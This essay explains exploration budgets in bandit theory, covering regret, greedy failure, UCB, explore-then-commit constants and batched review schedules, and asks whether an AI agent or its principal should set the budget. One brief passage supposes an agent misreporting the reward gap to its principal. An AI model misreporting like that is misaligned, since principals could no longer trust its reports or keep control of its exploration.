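# Should an AI agent control its own exploration budget?

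## What an exploration budget is and who can set it

In decision theory and machine learning, exploration means choosing an action partly to learn from its outcome, and not only for its likely reward. Exploitation means acting on what the agent already knows. Anyone who learns by acting has to divide their choices between the two, such as a doctor choosing treatments, a shop testing prices, or a program learning a game. An exploration budget is the amount of exploration the agent may do. A designer can fix that amount beforehand, write a formula that adjusts it as results come in, let training shape it, or let the agent set it.

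The downside of exploration often falls on someone other than the person who benefits. In medical trials, the original application of the theory, a patient who gets the weaker treatment today helps only later patients.

### Two sign-up pages

The standard model of the problem is the bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees the reward of only the option it chose. Slivkins explains in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) that the name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look identical but pay differently.

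*On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) uses a more everyday example, a company choosing between two layouts for its website. In an invented case, 10% of visitors subscribe on page A and 12% on page B. The company knows neither rate and expects 10,000 visitors this month. Each page is an *arm*, and the *reward* is 1 if a visitor subscribes and 0 otherwise. The *horizon*, T, is the number of rounds over which reward counts, here 10,000. The *gap*, Δ, is the difference in average reward between the best arm and another arm, here 0.02.

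*Regret* is the expected reward lost by not having chosen the best arm every time:

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(a_t) is the average reward of the arm the agent chose in round t. Showing page A to everybody gives a regret of 200 sign-ups. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues note in *Batched Bandit Problems* (2016) that with two arms, expected regret is the gap between their average rewards multiplied by the expected number of times the agent picks the worse arm. Regret is the same whether the agent picked that arm as a test or by mistake.

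### What goes wrong without exploration

Computer scientists call an agent greedy if it always picks the arm that looks best on the data so far. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes the classic way this fails. The agent tries each arm once, and the best arm happens to return 0 while another returns 1. The agent never tries the best arm again, because its average stays at zero while the other arm's average, after one success, always stays above zero.

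This happens often with the two sign-up pages. Usually neither page gets a sign-up from its first visitor, so the agent keeps choosing between them at random until one does, and that page then holds the lead for the rest of the month. Because the pages are nearly equally good, the leader is A, the worse page, about 45% of the time. The expected regret is roughly 90 sign-ups, and it would be roughly 180 with twice as many visitors. Bandit theorists count regret that grows in proportion to the horizon ("linear regret") as failure, because the average loss per round never shrinks.

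A longer trial period at the start makes a wrong ranking less likely but still possible. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) proves that greedy play after any fixed number of warm-up trials per arm still has linear regret in an ordinary bandit. For a given number of trials, there is a constant chance that the best arm ranks behind another and that greedy play never corrects the error. So a budget meant for long horizons has to grow with the horizon or respond to the data.

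Greedy play is safe in some problems. Slivkins and colleagues show that, when the set of possible reward patterns is finite, a greedy agent risks getting stuck for good exactly when the problem has a "decoy". A decoy is another possible state of the world in which some worse arm has the same reward as it does in reality, but is the best arm. If page B might convert at 5%, a steady 10% on page A gives the agent no reason to try page B. If the company knew that the two rates add up to 22%, page A's 10% would reveal that page B converts at 12%, and greedy play would be safe. In some models, sufficiently varied visitors can also make deliberate exploration unnecessary. Even when a decoy exists, the chance of getting stuck can be very small.

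### Three ways to count the budget

The company could write its budget as a number of trials, as a probability of exploring, or as an allowance of lost reward. Suppose that with probability 0.1 the site flips a coin between the two pages, and otherwise it shows the page with the better record. Slivkins's textbook calls this kind of policy epsilon-greedy. Its budget is 0.1 as a probability, or about 1,000 trials over the month. Half of those trials show page A, which loses 0.02 sign-ups per trial on average, so the budget as lost reward is 10 sign-ups.

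The company can fix the first two figures at the start. The third depends on the gap, which the company is still trying to learn. If the gap were 0.2, the company would lose 100 sign-ups over the same thousand trials. To cap the loss in advance, it has to either assume the largest possible gap or keep a running estimate of it.

Regret is different from all three figures, and a smaller budget can easily increase it. Suppose the company instead splits its first 1,000 visitors evenly between the two pages and then shows the winner to everyone else, a strategy known as explore-then-commit. The test again loses 10 sign-ups. But with 500 visitors per page, the weaker page still wins about 16% of the time, and the risk of choosing it adds an expected loss of 28 sign-ups.

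A total also leaves out timing. The epsilon-greedy site spreads its thousand trials over the month, while the explore-then-commit site uses them all in the first few days. Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) studied timing in *When should agents explore?*, using seven Atari games and agents that switched between an "explore" mode and an "exploit" mode. The share of exploratory steps was not enough to predict the score. In one comparison, two versions explored for a tenth of their steps, in bursts of ten. One started its bursts on a regular timer. The other started a burst when the rewards of the last few steps differed from the agent's predictions, and it learned to play better.

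### Four arrangements

Under a *fixed schedule*, someone sets the budget before any data arrive, and the data do not change it. Both website policies above are fixed schedules. The epsilon-greedy site uses its data to decide which page is in the lead, but it keeps exploring one time in ten even after the answer is obvious.

Under an *adaptive rule*, the designer fixes a formula in advance and the formula makes exploration depend on the data. The company could alternate the pages until the difference between them passes some threshold and then stop. The best-known rule goes further and has no separate testing phase at all. It is called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", and in the version that Slivkins presents, the agent tries each arm once and from then on picks the arm with the highest value of

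$$\mathrm{UCB}_t(a) = \bar\mu_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n_t(a)}}$$

The first term is the arm's average reward so far. The second shrinks as n_t(a), the number of times the agent has tried the arm, grows. An arm can therefore score highly because it has done well or because the agent has hardly tried it. Suppose page A has had 400 visitors and converted 12% of them, while page B has had 100 visitors and converted 8%. With a horizon of 10,000, page A scores about 0.12 + 0.21 = 0.33 and page B about 0.08 + 0.43 = 0.51, so the next visitor sees page B despite its worse record. The results determine how many trials page B gets in total, so nobody has to decide that number.

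An agent acquires a *learned rule* through training, without a designer writing it down. The usual method is meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many related tasks so that it becomes good at learning a new one. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The agent gets up to three attempts at the same puzzle. After a failure it writes a reflection, which it can read alongside the record of the attempt when it tries again. Its weights do not change between attempts. In training, each action earns credit for the reward from the rest of the current attempt plus a discounted share of the reward from later attempts. With the default discount of 0.6, success on the second attempt is worth 60% of success on the first, and success on the third is worth 36%. The trained agent beat agents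 trained with ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), 14 on MineSweeper and 19 on Webshop (a simulated online shop).

No line of code in that system specifies when to explore, but the designers still influence it through their choice of discount, number of attempts and puzzles. A higher discount makes it more worthwhile to explore on the first attempt. *MAGE* (2026), a similar method for language agents that play against others, trains on the reward of the final episode in a series, which leaves the earlier episodes mostly free for exploration. In a learned rule, the exploration budget is implicit in the training objective.

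*Discretion* is the agent's authority to choose how much or what to explore according to its own judgement and goals. A company grants discretion when it tells an agent to raise sign-ups and run whatever tests seem worthwhile. Discretion can have limits, such as a ceiling of 1,000 trials. An agent with discretion may well have learned its exploration habits in training, but "learned" describes where its policy came from, not what it has permission to decide.

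### Adaptivity is not authority

Adaptivity is easily confused with authority. Adaptivity is whether exploration responds to the data, while authority is about who chose the response and for what goal. UCB is highly adaptive, since every reward can change what it does next, but it has no discretion. The designer chose the formula, the constant inside the square root and the reward that goes into the average. Conversely, an agent with full discretion might set itself a fixed schedule by deciding on the first morning to test for exactly 1,000 visitors and never reconsidering.

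Pîslar and colleagues offer a less clear-cut example. They "delegate" the settings for when to start and stop exploring to a controller, a bandit algorithm that adjusts them during training. The resulting exploration differs from game to game and changes over time. But the researchers chose the available settings and designed the controller to maximise the game score, so this is still an adaptive rule, applied to the settings that govern exploration.

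Many results in the bandit literature show that adaptive exploration beats a fixed schedule. The principal can get this benefit by writing an adaptive rule, so these results don't show that the agent should control its own budget. The case for discretion also requires that the agent knows or can work out things that nobody could have put into a rule beforehand.

### Exploration in training and in use

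An episode is one complete attempt at a task. During training, the designer's algorithm normally handles exploration across episodes. It injects random actions or adds an exploration bonus (extra reward for novelty, surprise or variety) so that, over thousands of episodes, the training data cover more of what can happen. The policy being trained does not weigh the value of that information, because ordinary training gives it no reward for a sacrifice in one episode that benefits the next.

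Exploration within an episode is different, because the trained policy does it. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical robot chef that enters an unfamiliar kitchen and opens every cabinet to find the pots and the food. The robot does this because opening cabinets led to cooked meals in training, not because someone added randomness to its actions.

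Training can teach a policy to explore if the benefit of exploring arrives within the period over which training counts reward. Otherwise, the designer has to impose exploration from outside. The word "episode" can mislead here because this period can span several attempts at a task. The puzzle-solving agent of Jiang and colleagues explores in one attempt in order to succeed in the next, and its trained policy does the exploring even though this crosses an episode boundary. Beck and colleagues deal with this by treating the whole series of attempts at one task as a single long episode.

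A designer can reduce imposed exploration or turn it off before release, but can't do the same for exploration by the policy, because the same network both explores and exploits.

The distinction between training and use is less clear when an agent keeps learning during use. Suppose the company's agent updates its weights every night from that day's visits. Every visit then both serves a customer and provides training data. A random page inserted by the designer's algorithm loses the company sign-ups, and the pages the agent picks determine what tomorrow's version will learn from. A limit that counts only the designer's random trials would therefore miss much of the exploration.

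### The principal's objective as the standard

In economics, an *agent* acts on behalf of a *principal*, which can be a person or an organisation. In the example, the company is the principal and the software is the agent. Exploration is judged by the principal's objective, so the principal's rewards and horizon determine what counts as regret. Exploration departs from that objective when the agent explores too much or too little, or tries to answer the wrong question.

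Designers sometimes encourage exploration by rewarding an agent for reducing its uncertainty about the task. Beck and colleagues, who survey some of these methods, warn that such rewards may produce more exploration than the task needs.

Slivkins and colleagues describe online platforms where users explore too little. The platform wants people to try and review new products but cannot force them to. Users gravitate to familiar and well-reviewed items, because they bear the cost of a bad purchase while later customers get most of the benefit of the review. Like these users, a software agent can calculate correctly and still explore too little, if its horizon is too short. Exploration is more valuable when more rounds remain, so an agent that counts only this month's sign-ups will explore less than suits a company that plans to use the winning page for two years.

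Exploration aimed at the wrong question is harder to spot, because the amount of exploration may be reasonable. The robot chef could spend its first minutes in a new kitchen studying the wall decorations, which would teach it about the kitchen but not help it cook dinner. One method in the survey, DREAM, guards against this by first identifying which information the cooking policy uses and then training a separate exploration policy to recover only that information.

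## Fixed schedules compared with adaptive rules

Even if the agent and the principal want exactly the same thing, the principal still has to choose between fixing the exploration budget beforehand and writing a rule that reacts to results. Bandit theorists have worked out how much this choice affects performance, and in the simplest case they know the exact constants.

### How much exploration is unavoidable

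In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that every consistently good strategy has to do a minimum amount of exploration. "Consistently good" means that regret grows more slowly than any positive power of the horizon T, even T^0.01, whatever the arms' average rewards are. Without this condition there would be no minimum, because the strategy "always show page B" never explores and has zero regret if B is the better page. The condition excludes that strategy because its regret is linear if B is the worse page.

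Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, restate the result. Under mild assumptions about the rewards, and for long horizons, the expected number of times the agent chooses an inferior arm j is at least about

$$\mathbb{E}[N_j(T)] \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\log T}{D(p_j \,\|\, p^*)}$$

The logarithm is natural, and p_j and p* are the reward distributions of arm j and of the best arm. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one trial of arm j gives, on average, against the possibility that arm j has the same reward distribution as the best arm. If rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, D equals Δ²/2. The agent then has to try the worse arm about 2 log(T)/Δ² times, and loses about 2 log(T)/Δ in expected reward by doing so.

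An agent has to keep testing an arm that looks worse because its results so far might have come from a world where that arm is better. Suppose arm 1 is better than arm 2 by Δ, and compare this with a second world that is identical except that arm 2 is slightly better than arm 1. Only trials of arm 2 can distinguish the two worlds. After n such trials, results typical of the first world still occur in the second with a probability of roughly e^(−nΔ²/2). An agent that dropped arm 2 after seeing those results would, in the second world, miss the best arm for nearly all T rounds. To keep that expected loss small, the probability has to fall to about 1/T, which takes about 2 log(T)/Δ² trials of arm 2.

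Exploration becomes less frequent but never stops. With a gap of 0.2, each tenfold increase in the horizon adds about 115 trials to the minimum. An agent that explores with a constant probability eventually explores far more than it needs to.

### What it costs to commit

Garivier and colleagues found the best achievable regret for two arms with normally distributed rewards of variance 1. They compared strategies that can switch arms at any time ("fully sequential") with explore-then-commit strategies that alternate between the arms during the test. The length of the test can depend on the results, or the designer can fix it beforehand. For long horizons the best possible regret is C log(T)/Δ, with these values of C:

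| | Fully sequential | Explore-then-commit, length set by the data | Explore-then-commit, fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap unknown | 2 | 4 | no logarithmic regret possible |
| Gap known | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |

Only the last column contains fixed schedules. The strategies in the other two columns are adaptive rules.

A fixed test length fails when the gap is unknown because no single length suits every gap. Garivier and colleagues show that regret grows like a power of the horizon T if the number of trials per arm is a constant fraction below 4 log(T)/Δ². A test of 100 log(T) trials per arm is therefore long enough for gaps above 0.2, but for any smaller gap, regret eventually grows like a power of T. A test of (log T)² trials per arm would eventually be long enough for any gap, but the test alone would make regret grow faster than log T.

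When the gap is known, exploring for a fixed length of time works, but it loses four times as much reward as letting the data decide when to stop. The difference follows from a result by the statistician Abraham Wald, who showed in the 1940s that a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough needs far fewer observations on average than a fixed-length test. A fixed-length test has to be long enough for runs where the evidence builds slowly, so in other runs it continues after the evidence is already strong enough.

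The factor of two between the first two columns comes from the duty to commit. Garivier and colleagues derive the constants in both columns from one inequality. For any rival world in which the arms' ranking is reversed, and for long horizons,

$$\mathbb{E}[N_1]\,\frac{(\mu_1'-\mu_1)^2}{2} + \mathbb{E}[N_2]\,\frac{(\mu_2'-\mu_2)^2}{2} \;\gtrsim\; \log T$$

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the real average rewards, μ₁′ and μ₂′ are the averages in the rival world, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of trials the agent uses to make its choice. The left side is the expected evidence against the rival world.

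A fully sequential agent plays the better arm almost all the time, so it learns that arm's average almost perfectly without extra exploration. It could still mistake the true situation only for one in which arm 2's average is higher by at least Δ. Setting that alternative average, μ₂′, just above μ₁ gives N₂ ≥ 2 log(T)/Δ² plays of arm 2. An agent that must commit after testing has equally many trials of each arm, so both averages are uncertain. The alternative can then lower arm 1's average by Δ/2 and raise arm 2's by the same amount. Two small shifts are harder to detect than one large one because evidence grows with the square of the shift, so this agent needs 4 log(T)/Δ² trials of each arm.

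Knowing the gap helps because the agent can rule out every rival set of arm means with a different gap. For the sequential agent, the nearest remaining rival raises arm 2's mean by 2Δ. For the committing agent, it swaps the two means, moving each by Δ. The inequality then gives 1/2 for the sequential agent and 1 for the committing agent.

*Double Explore-then-Commit* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2020) confirmed that the loss comes from committing only once. Its strategy tests both arms, then plays the winner for long enough to estimate its average well. It then tests the other arm again, compares it with the winner, and commits for good. This second test is enough to recover the constants 2 and 1/2, so the agent does not need to be free to switch in every round.

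The factor of two also depends on the number of arms. Garivier and colleagues show that if the K − 1 inferior arms are all equally bad, a well-designed explore-then-commit strategy has at most 1 + 1/√(K−1) times the minimum regret. With ten arms, this factor is 1.33.

### A budget tuned for the wrong gap

At a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the regret of a fixed test with n trials per arm is

$$R = \Delta\left[\,n + (T-2n)\,\Phi\!\left(-\Delta\sqrt{n/2}\right)\right]$$

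where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The first term counts the test rounds spent on the worse arm. The second is the number of remaining rounds multiplied by the chance that the worse arm wins the test. The formula of Garivier and colleagues for a good n gives 283 trials per arm if the designer expects a gap of 0.2, 1,163 for a gap of 0.05 and 23 for a gap of 1. The regret of each design under each true gap is:

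| Design | True gap 0.05 | True gap 0.2 | True gap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,163 trials per arm (tuned for 0.05) | 102 | 233 | 1,163 |
| 283 trials per arm (tuned for 0.2) | 144 | 73 | 283 |
| 23 trials per arm (tuned for 1) | 216 | 500 | 26 |

The middle design has a regret of 73 if the designer guessed the gap correctly. If the gap is actually 0.05, the worse arm wins the test 28% of the time and regret is 144, compared with 102 for the right design for that gap. If the gap is 1, the better arm is clear almost immediately, but the test continues for another 260 trials per arm, and regret is about eleven times that of the right design.

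An adaptive rule avoids most of this. One of the rules that Garivier and colleagues analyse alternates between the arms until the difference between their averages exceeds

$$\sqrt{\frac{4\log\left(T/(2n)\right)}{n}}$$

and then commits. The rule doesn't use the gap. If the observed difference matched the true gap exactly, the rule would stop after about 22 trials per arm for a gap of 1, about 290 for a gap of 0.2 and about 1,700 for a gap of 0.05. These are close to the tuned lengths for the two larger gaps and on the cautious side for the smallest. Actual stopping times vary with luck.

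An adaptive rule helps even when the designer knows the gap between the arms' mean rewards. With a gap of 0.2, a version of Wald's test stops exploring when one arm's total reward is about 30 ahead of the other's. By Wald's standard approximations, this takes around 150 trials per arm on average and leads to regret of about 35, half that of the best fixed design.

### Why the constants overstate regret here

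The long-run formula gives a loss of 4 log(10,000)/0.2, or 184, for the best fixed design when the gap is known to be 0.2, but the design actually loses 73. For a gap of 0.05, the formula gives 737, which is more than the 500 an agent would lose by choosing the worse arm in every round.

The formula uses log(T), while the more exact bound of Garivier and colleagues depends mainly on log(TΔ²/4.46). TΔ² is roughly the ratio of the horizon to the number of rounds it takes to notice the gap at all, which is on the order of 1/Δ². For a gap of 0.2, TΔ² is 400, so the logarithm in the bound is about 4.5, while log(T) is 9.2. The full bound comes to 77, close to the true value of 73. As the horizon grows, the ratio between the two formulas approaches one very slowly, while their absolute difference keeps increasing.

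The Lai–Robbins limit has the same weakness. For the two sign-up pages, with rates of 10% and 12%, the limit is 4,620 visitors shown page A, or 92 lost sign-ups. The expected loss was only 38 for the explore-then-commit site that tested each page on 500 visitors. This result doesn't violate the theorem, which is about behavior as the horizon goes to infinity.

*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) measured the discrepancy on real movie ratings. The agent chose among ten popular films and earned a reward of 1 whenever the rating was at least 4 stars. After 20,000 rounds, algorithms that match the Lai–Robbins limit in the long run had regret between 53% and 81% of that limit. UCB1, the version of UCB described earlier, had regret four times the limit, so the choice of adaptive rule mattered more than the looseness of the formula.

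The ranking of strategies can also change at short horizons. In simulations with a gap of 0.2, Garivier and colleagues found that the explore-then-commit rule for unknown gaps did very well at first and fell behind only when TΔ² was much larger than 10. The equivalent figure for the sign-up pages, after dividing by the variance of the rewards, is about 41. A company planning one month ahead may therefore lose little by committing, even though committing doubles its regret in the long run.

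### Random exploration that fades

A fixed schedule can achieve logarithmic regret if it spreads its exploration over time and the designer knows something about the gap. Auer and colleagues analysed a version of epsilon-greedy in which the probability of exploring in round t is

$$\varepsilon_t = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{cK}{d^2 t}\right\}$$

where K is the number of arms, c is a constant and d is a number no larger than the smallest gap. Because the probability falls like 1/t, the total amount of exploration grows like log(T), which is the rate that Lai and Robbins showed to be necessary. With a large enough c, such as anything above 5, the chance of choosing a bad arm in round t also falls like 1/t.

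The schedule is hard to use when d must be small, because the agent then chooses at random for a long time. With two arms, c = 5 and d = 0.2, it chooses at random for the first 250 rounds, and its exploration rate falls to 10% by round 2,500 and 2.5% by round 10,000. For the two sign-up pages, d can be at most 0.02, so the random phase would last 25,000 rounds and the company would assign all 10,000 of the month's visitors at random. A larger d or a smaller c would shorten the phase, but the proof would no longer apply.

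Auer and colleagues also ran experiments on seven sets of arms, with 100,000 rounds each, and gave the schedule the true gap. When they tuned c to each problem, the fading schedule was almost always the best method they tried. But no single value of c worked reasonably well on every problem, and performance usually dropped quickly as c moved away from its best value. Regret grew linearly when c was too small, and logarithmically but with a large constant when c was too large. A variant of UCB that adjusts its bonus to the observed variance did about as well in most cases without tuning, although they couldn't prove a regret bound for it.

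### The case for fixing the budget

The main argument for a fixed schedule is that its data are easier to use. If the company shows each page to 500 visitors chosen at random, the two averages are ordinary sample means, which it can compare using standard statistical methods. An auditor can check compliance by counting visitors. The company can also calculate the test's maximum cost in advance for any gap between the pages that it considers possible.

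Adaptive sampling makes averages come out too low overall, and *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains why. If an arm starts with a lucky streak, it gets more trials, which pull its average back down towards the truth. After an unlucky streak, it gets few further trials, so its average stays too low.

For UCB1 the bias is usually modest. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, derive its size for long horizons. It is largest when two arms tie for best, where it shrinks only like 1/√(log T) over T rounds. With two equally good arms and rewards of variance 1, their formula gives a bias of about 0.12 standard errors after 10,000 rounds and 0.08 after 100 million. That is enough to skew a one-sided test, though in two-sided tests the main effects cancel. They also find that UCB rules that explore more have less bias but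 more regret.

Adaptive rules that reduce regret further can make confidence intervals less reliable. In *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms*, Praharaj and Khamaru (2025) studied refinements of UCB whose worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the best possible. UCB1 misses that standard by a factor of √(log T). Under the refined rules, the number of trials each arm receives does not settle around a predictable value, even over long horizons. The arms' average rewards then do not follow a normal distribution, so ordinary confidence intervals can be wrong. Some other intervals remain valid under any sampling rule, but they are often much wider.

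An analyst can also repair the data by using the known probability of showing each page. Suppose the epsilon-greedy site shows the trailing page with probability 0.05. Counting each sign-up on that page 20 times and each sign-up on the leading page 1/0.95 times gives estimates that are correct on average. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) describes this method, called inverse propensity scoring, and warns that the estimates become noisy when probabilities are small. UCB shows a given page with probability one or zero, so the method cannot correct its data. The paper calls the logs of greedy and confidence-bound methods unfit for later experiments of this kind.

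This argument supports randomising, which an adaptive rule can also do. Thompson sampling, for instance, chooses each arm with the probability that it is the best given the data so far, and Wang and colleagues note that reweighting suits it. A principal who wants usable data can require a minimum probability for every arm and let the rest of the rule adapt. The only advantage unique to a fixed test is simplicity, since nobody has to reconstruct what the rule would have done in each round. For a one-off decision with a roughly known gap, that simplicity may well justify the extra regret.

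### When no exploration budget is needed

In some settings the best exploration budget is zero. As described earlier, a greedy agent risks getting stuck whenever a decoy exists, as one normally does in a plain bandit. But it can still do well if it keeps getting information about the arms it isn't favouring without deliberately exploring them.

Varied visitors can do this. In a contextual bandit the agent sees some features of each visitor before choosing, and the best arm may differ from visitor to visitor. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that with two arms, and rewards that depend linearly on the features, greedy play achieves the best possible growth rate of regret under a condition they call covariate diversity. For every vector u, the matrix

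$$\mathbb{E}\left[XX^\top \,\mathbb{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\right]$$

must have all its eigenvalues above some fixed positive number, where X is the visitor's list of features. In practical terms, whatever the agent currently believes, some visitors still look better suited to each arm, and those visitors differ from one another in every relevant respect. The agent therefore keeps learning about both arms just by serving each visitor as well as it can. The condition fails in the two-page example, where the agent knows nothing about visitors and one page looks best for everyone.

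*Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) contains a stronger result for linear rewards. Under similar diversity conditions, greedy regret grows at almost the best rate any algorithm could achieve on the same problem. But Slivkins and colleagues find that even with diversity, greedy play fails on almost all instances if the model of rewards is very flexible, requiring only that similar visitors and arms yield similar rewards. They also point out that where greedy play succeeds in their theory, the problem is easy enough that any reasonable algorithm would too.

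Bietti and colleagues tested contextual methods on more than 500 datasets, which they turned into bandit problems by hiding the outcomes of the actions the agent didn't take. A confidence-based method did best overall, and the plain greedy method was a close second, ahead of most methods that explore on purpose. But on some datasets, the greedy method did badly while a more exploratory one did well. The datasets also didn't include changes over time, which give an agent a reason to recheck old conclusions.

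Greedy play can do better when many of the arms are good. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) studies problems with at least √T arms for T rounds, which means at least 100 arms for 10,000 rounds, and assumes that a fair share of the arms are close to the best. The greedy agent soon drops arms that perform poorly, and with so many to try, it is likely to find a good one that keeps performing well. It may never find the very best arm, but it loses little by missing it. UCB spends too many trials telling mediocre arms apart. In simulations, greedy play on a random subset of the arms beat every other method tested, and for yes-or-no rewards the researchers proved that its regret grows at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor and Louëdec, 2021) reaches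 a similar conclusion and adds that the disadvantage of greedy play is smaller over short horizons.

A principal often can't tell in advance whether these conditions hold. Bastani and colleagues propose an adaptive rule, Greedy-First, that starts with no exploration and switches to a standard exploring algorithm if ongoing checks show that its estimates aren't improving as fast as they should. Greedy-First keeps the usual regret guarantee without assuming diversity, and on average it explores less than algorithms that explore from the start.

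### Information about the gap

With a known gap, C falls from 4 for a fixed test to 1/2 for a fully sequential strategy, an eightfold reduction that comes from responding to data. The principal can get the full reduction by writing an adaptive rule, so it is not a reason to give the agent discretion.

The difference between the two rows of constants seems to give a better argument for letting the agent control its budget. Knowing the gap cuts the fully sequential constant from 2 to 1/2, so an agent that knew the gap when its principal didn't could avoid three quarters of the long-run regret. But if the agent can state the gap, the principal can put it into the formula and still control the budget. That works only if the agent reports the gap truthfully. These models assume that the agent and principal share one objective, so the agent has no reason to misreport it.

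## How often the budget must be revised

UCB revises its plan after every reward, which many principals can't do. In a clinical trial, each patient's outcome may take six months to observe, and a manager who wants to approve every change of plan has limited time.

Bandit theorists model this by dividing the T rounds into M *batches*. Within a batch, the agent follows a plan based only on results from earlier batches, and it sees the new results when the batch ends. The *grid* is the list of times when batches end. The designer fixes a *static* grid before any data arrive. With an *adaptive* grid, the results so far help determine when the next batch ends. M batches allow M − 1 useful reviews, because nothing is left to decide after the last batch.

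### What a few reviews achieve

Worst-case regret is the regret under whichever average rewards make it largest. With continuous revision it grows like √T. Perchet and colleagues proved that with two arms and M batches, the best achievable worst-case regret grows like

$$T^{\,1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended this to K arms, which multiplies the regret by √K. For two arms and a million rounds, with constants and logarithms dropped, the formula gives:

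| Batches | Regret | Reviews after round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | none |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 2,700; 139,000 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 1,250; 44,000; 263,000; 640,000 |
| Continuous revision | 1,000 | every round |

A single review brings most of the improvement, and four reviews come within about 25% of continuous revision. Each extra batch roughly halves the distance between the exponent and 1/2, so about log log T batches are enough for the optimal rate over T rounds. With the outer logarithm in base 2, that is about four batches for a million rounds, and squaring the number of rounds to a trillion adds one more.

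### How each batch narrows the candidates

The strategy that Gao and colleagues analyse tries all remaining arms equally often during each batch. At the review, it drops every arm whose average trails the leader's by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{12\log(TK)}{n}}$$

where n is the number of trials each remaining arm has had. In the last batch it plays only the leader. With two arms and the five-batch grid above, an arm must trail by 0.53 for the agent to drop it at the first review, but by only 0.09 at the second, 0.04 at the third and 0.02 at the fourth.

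The review times follow from the same idea. If a review at time t keeps an arm, the arm's gap is probably no larger than about 1/√t. Playing it until the next review, at time s, therefore adds at most about s/√t to the regret. In the first batch, the gap could be as large as 1, so the regret can equal the batch's length. The worst case is smallest when every batch has the same maximum regret, a. The first review then comes at time a, and each later one at a times the square root of the previous review time. This gives review times of a, a^(3/2), a^(7/4) and so on. Setting the last of these equal to T gives the formula for regret.

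Equal spacing does much worse. With five equal batches, the first review comes at round 200,000. If one arm is worse by 1 per round, the agent has lost 100,000 by then. Perchet and colleagues show that a loss of order T/M is unavoidable with equal batches, which statisticians often use in clinical trials. Sometimes the review dates have to follow the principal's calendar. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) studies learners that cannot choose when they update, and identifies a measure of the schedule that captures how many times larger their regret becomes.

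Perchet and colleagues also ran simulations with normally distributed rewards and a gap of 0.1. At horizons between 10,000 and 40,000, their five-batch strategy had lower regret than UCB2, a variant of UCB that used roughly 50 batches. UCB2 usually did better in their other comparisons, but it can take much longer to run. For a study that measures infections six months after treatment, they calculate that their grid would take 1.5 years, while UCB2 could take 28.

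### Doing well when the problem is easy

The worst-case standard is lenient on easy problems. If the gap is 1, an agent that revises continuously loses only a few dozen units of reward over a million rounds, while an agent using the five-batch grid tries the worse arm 625 times before its first review.

A stricter standard requires regret close to log(T)/Δ for every possible gap Δ. A gap takes roughly 1/Δ² rounds to detect, and a review has to follow soon afterwards. Since the designer doesn't know the gap, the time of each review should be a constant multiple of the time of the previous one. With M batches, that multiple is about T^(1/M), and regret can exceed log(T)/Δ by the same factor. For a million rounds and five batches, the factor is about 16.

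Gao and colleagues prove that this standard requires at least about log T / log log T batches, and that about log T are enough. For a million rounds, these are about 5 and 14, again with constants dropped. The lower figure looks low because the theorem ignores logarithmic factors, and with that many batches T^(1/M) equals log T, which is about 14 here.

These counts apply to a single schedule that must work for every gap. If the problem stays the same while the horizon grows, far fewer batches are enough. For arms whose rewards are a linear function of known features, Ren, Jin and Xu (2024) show in *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* that three batches are enough to match the best long-run regret, including its constant factor. They also show that no strategy can match it with fewer than three on average.

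Choosing the review dates based on the data hardly improves the worst case. Gao and colleagues find that doing so could reduce regret by at most a factor of about M², which matters little over very long horizons but could matter over short ones. Ma, Chen and Scarlett (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Batched Kernelized Bandits* for problems where the agent searches for the highest point of an unknown smooth function.

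But using the data to set review dates can reduce the number of reviews. *Batched Thompson Sampling* (Kalkanlı and Özgür, 2021) ends a batch once some arm has appeared in enough new "cycles", where a cycle lasts until the agent has played two different arms. As the agent becomes confident, it switches arms less often, so cycles lengthen and reviews become rarer. For a given problem, the method needs about log log T batches on average, and never more than about log T. Unlike the grids in the table, it doesn't require the horizon in advance.

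### The price of not knowing the difficulty

A designer who knows the gap needs only one well-timed review, and additional reviews partly make up for not knowing it.

Jiang and Ma (2025), in *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits*, calculated how much reward an agent loses through this ignorance in a richer setting. The agent sees some features of each visitor and chooses between two arms, whose average rewards vary smoothly with those features. The difficulty depends on a *margin parameter*, which describes how rarely the two arms are nearly tied. The agent can settle most choices early if near-ties are rare, but it needs more data before a review is useful if they are common.

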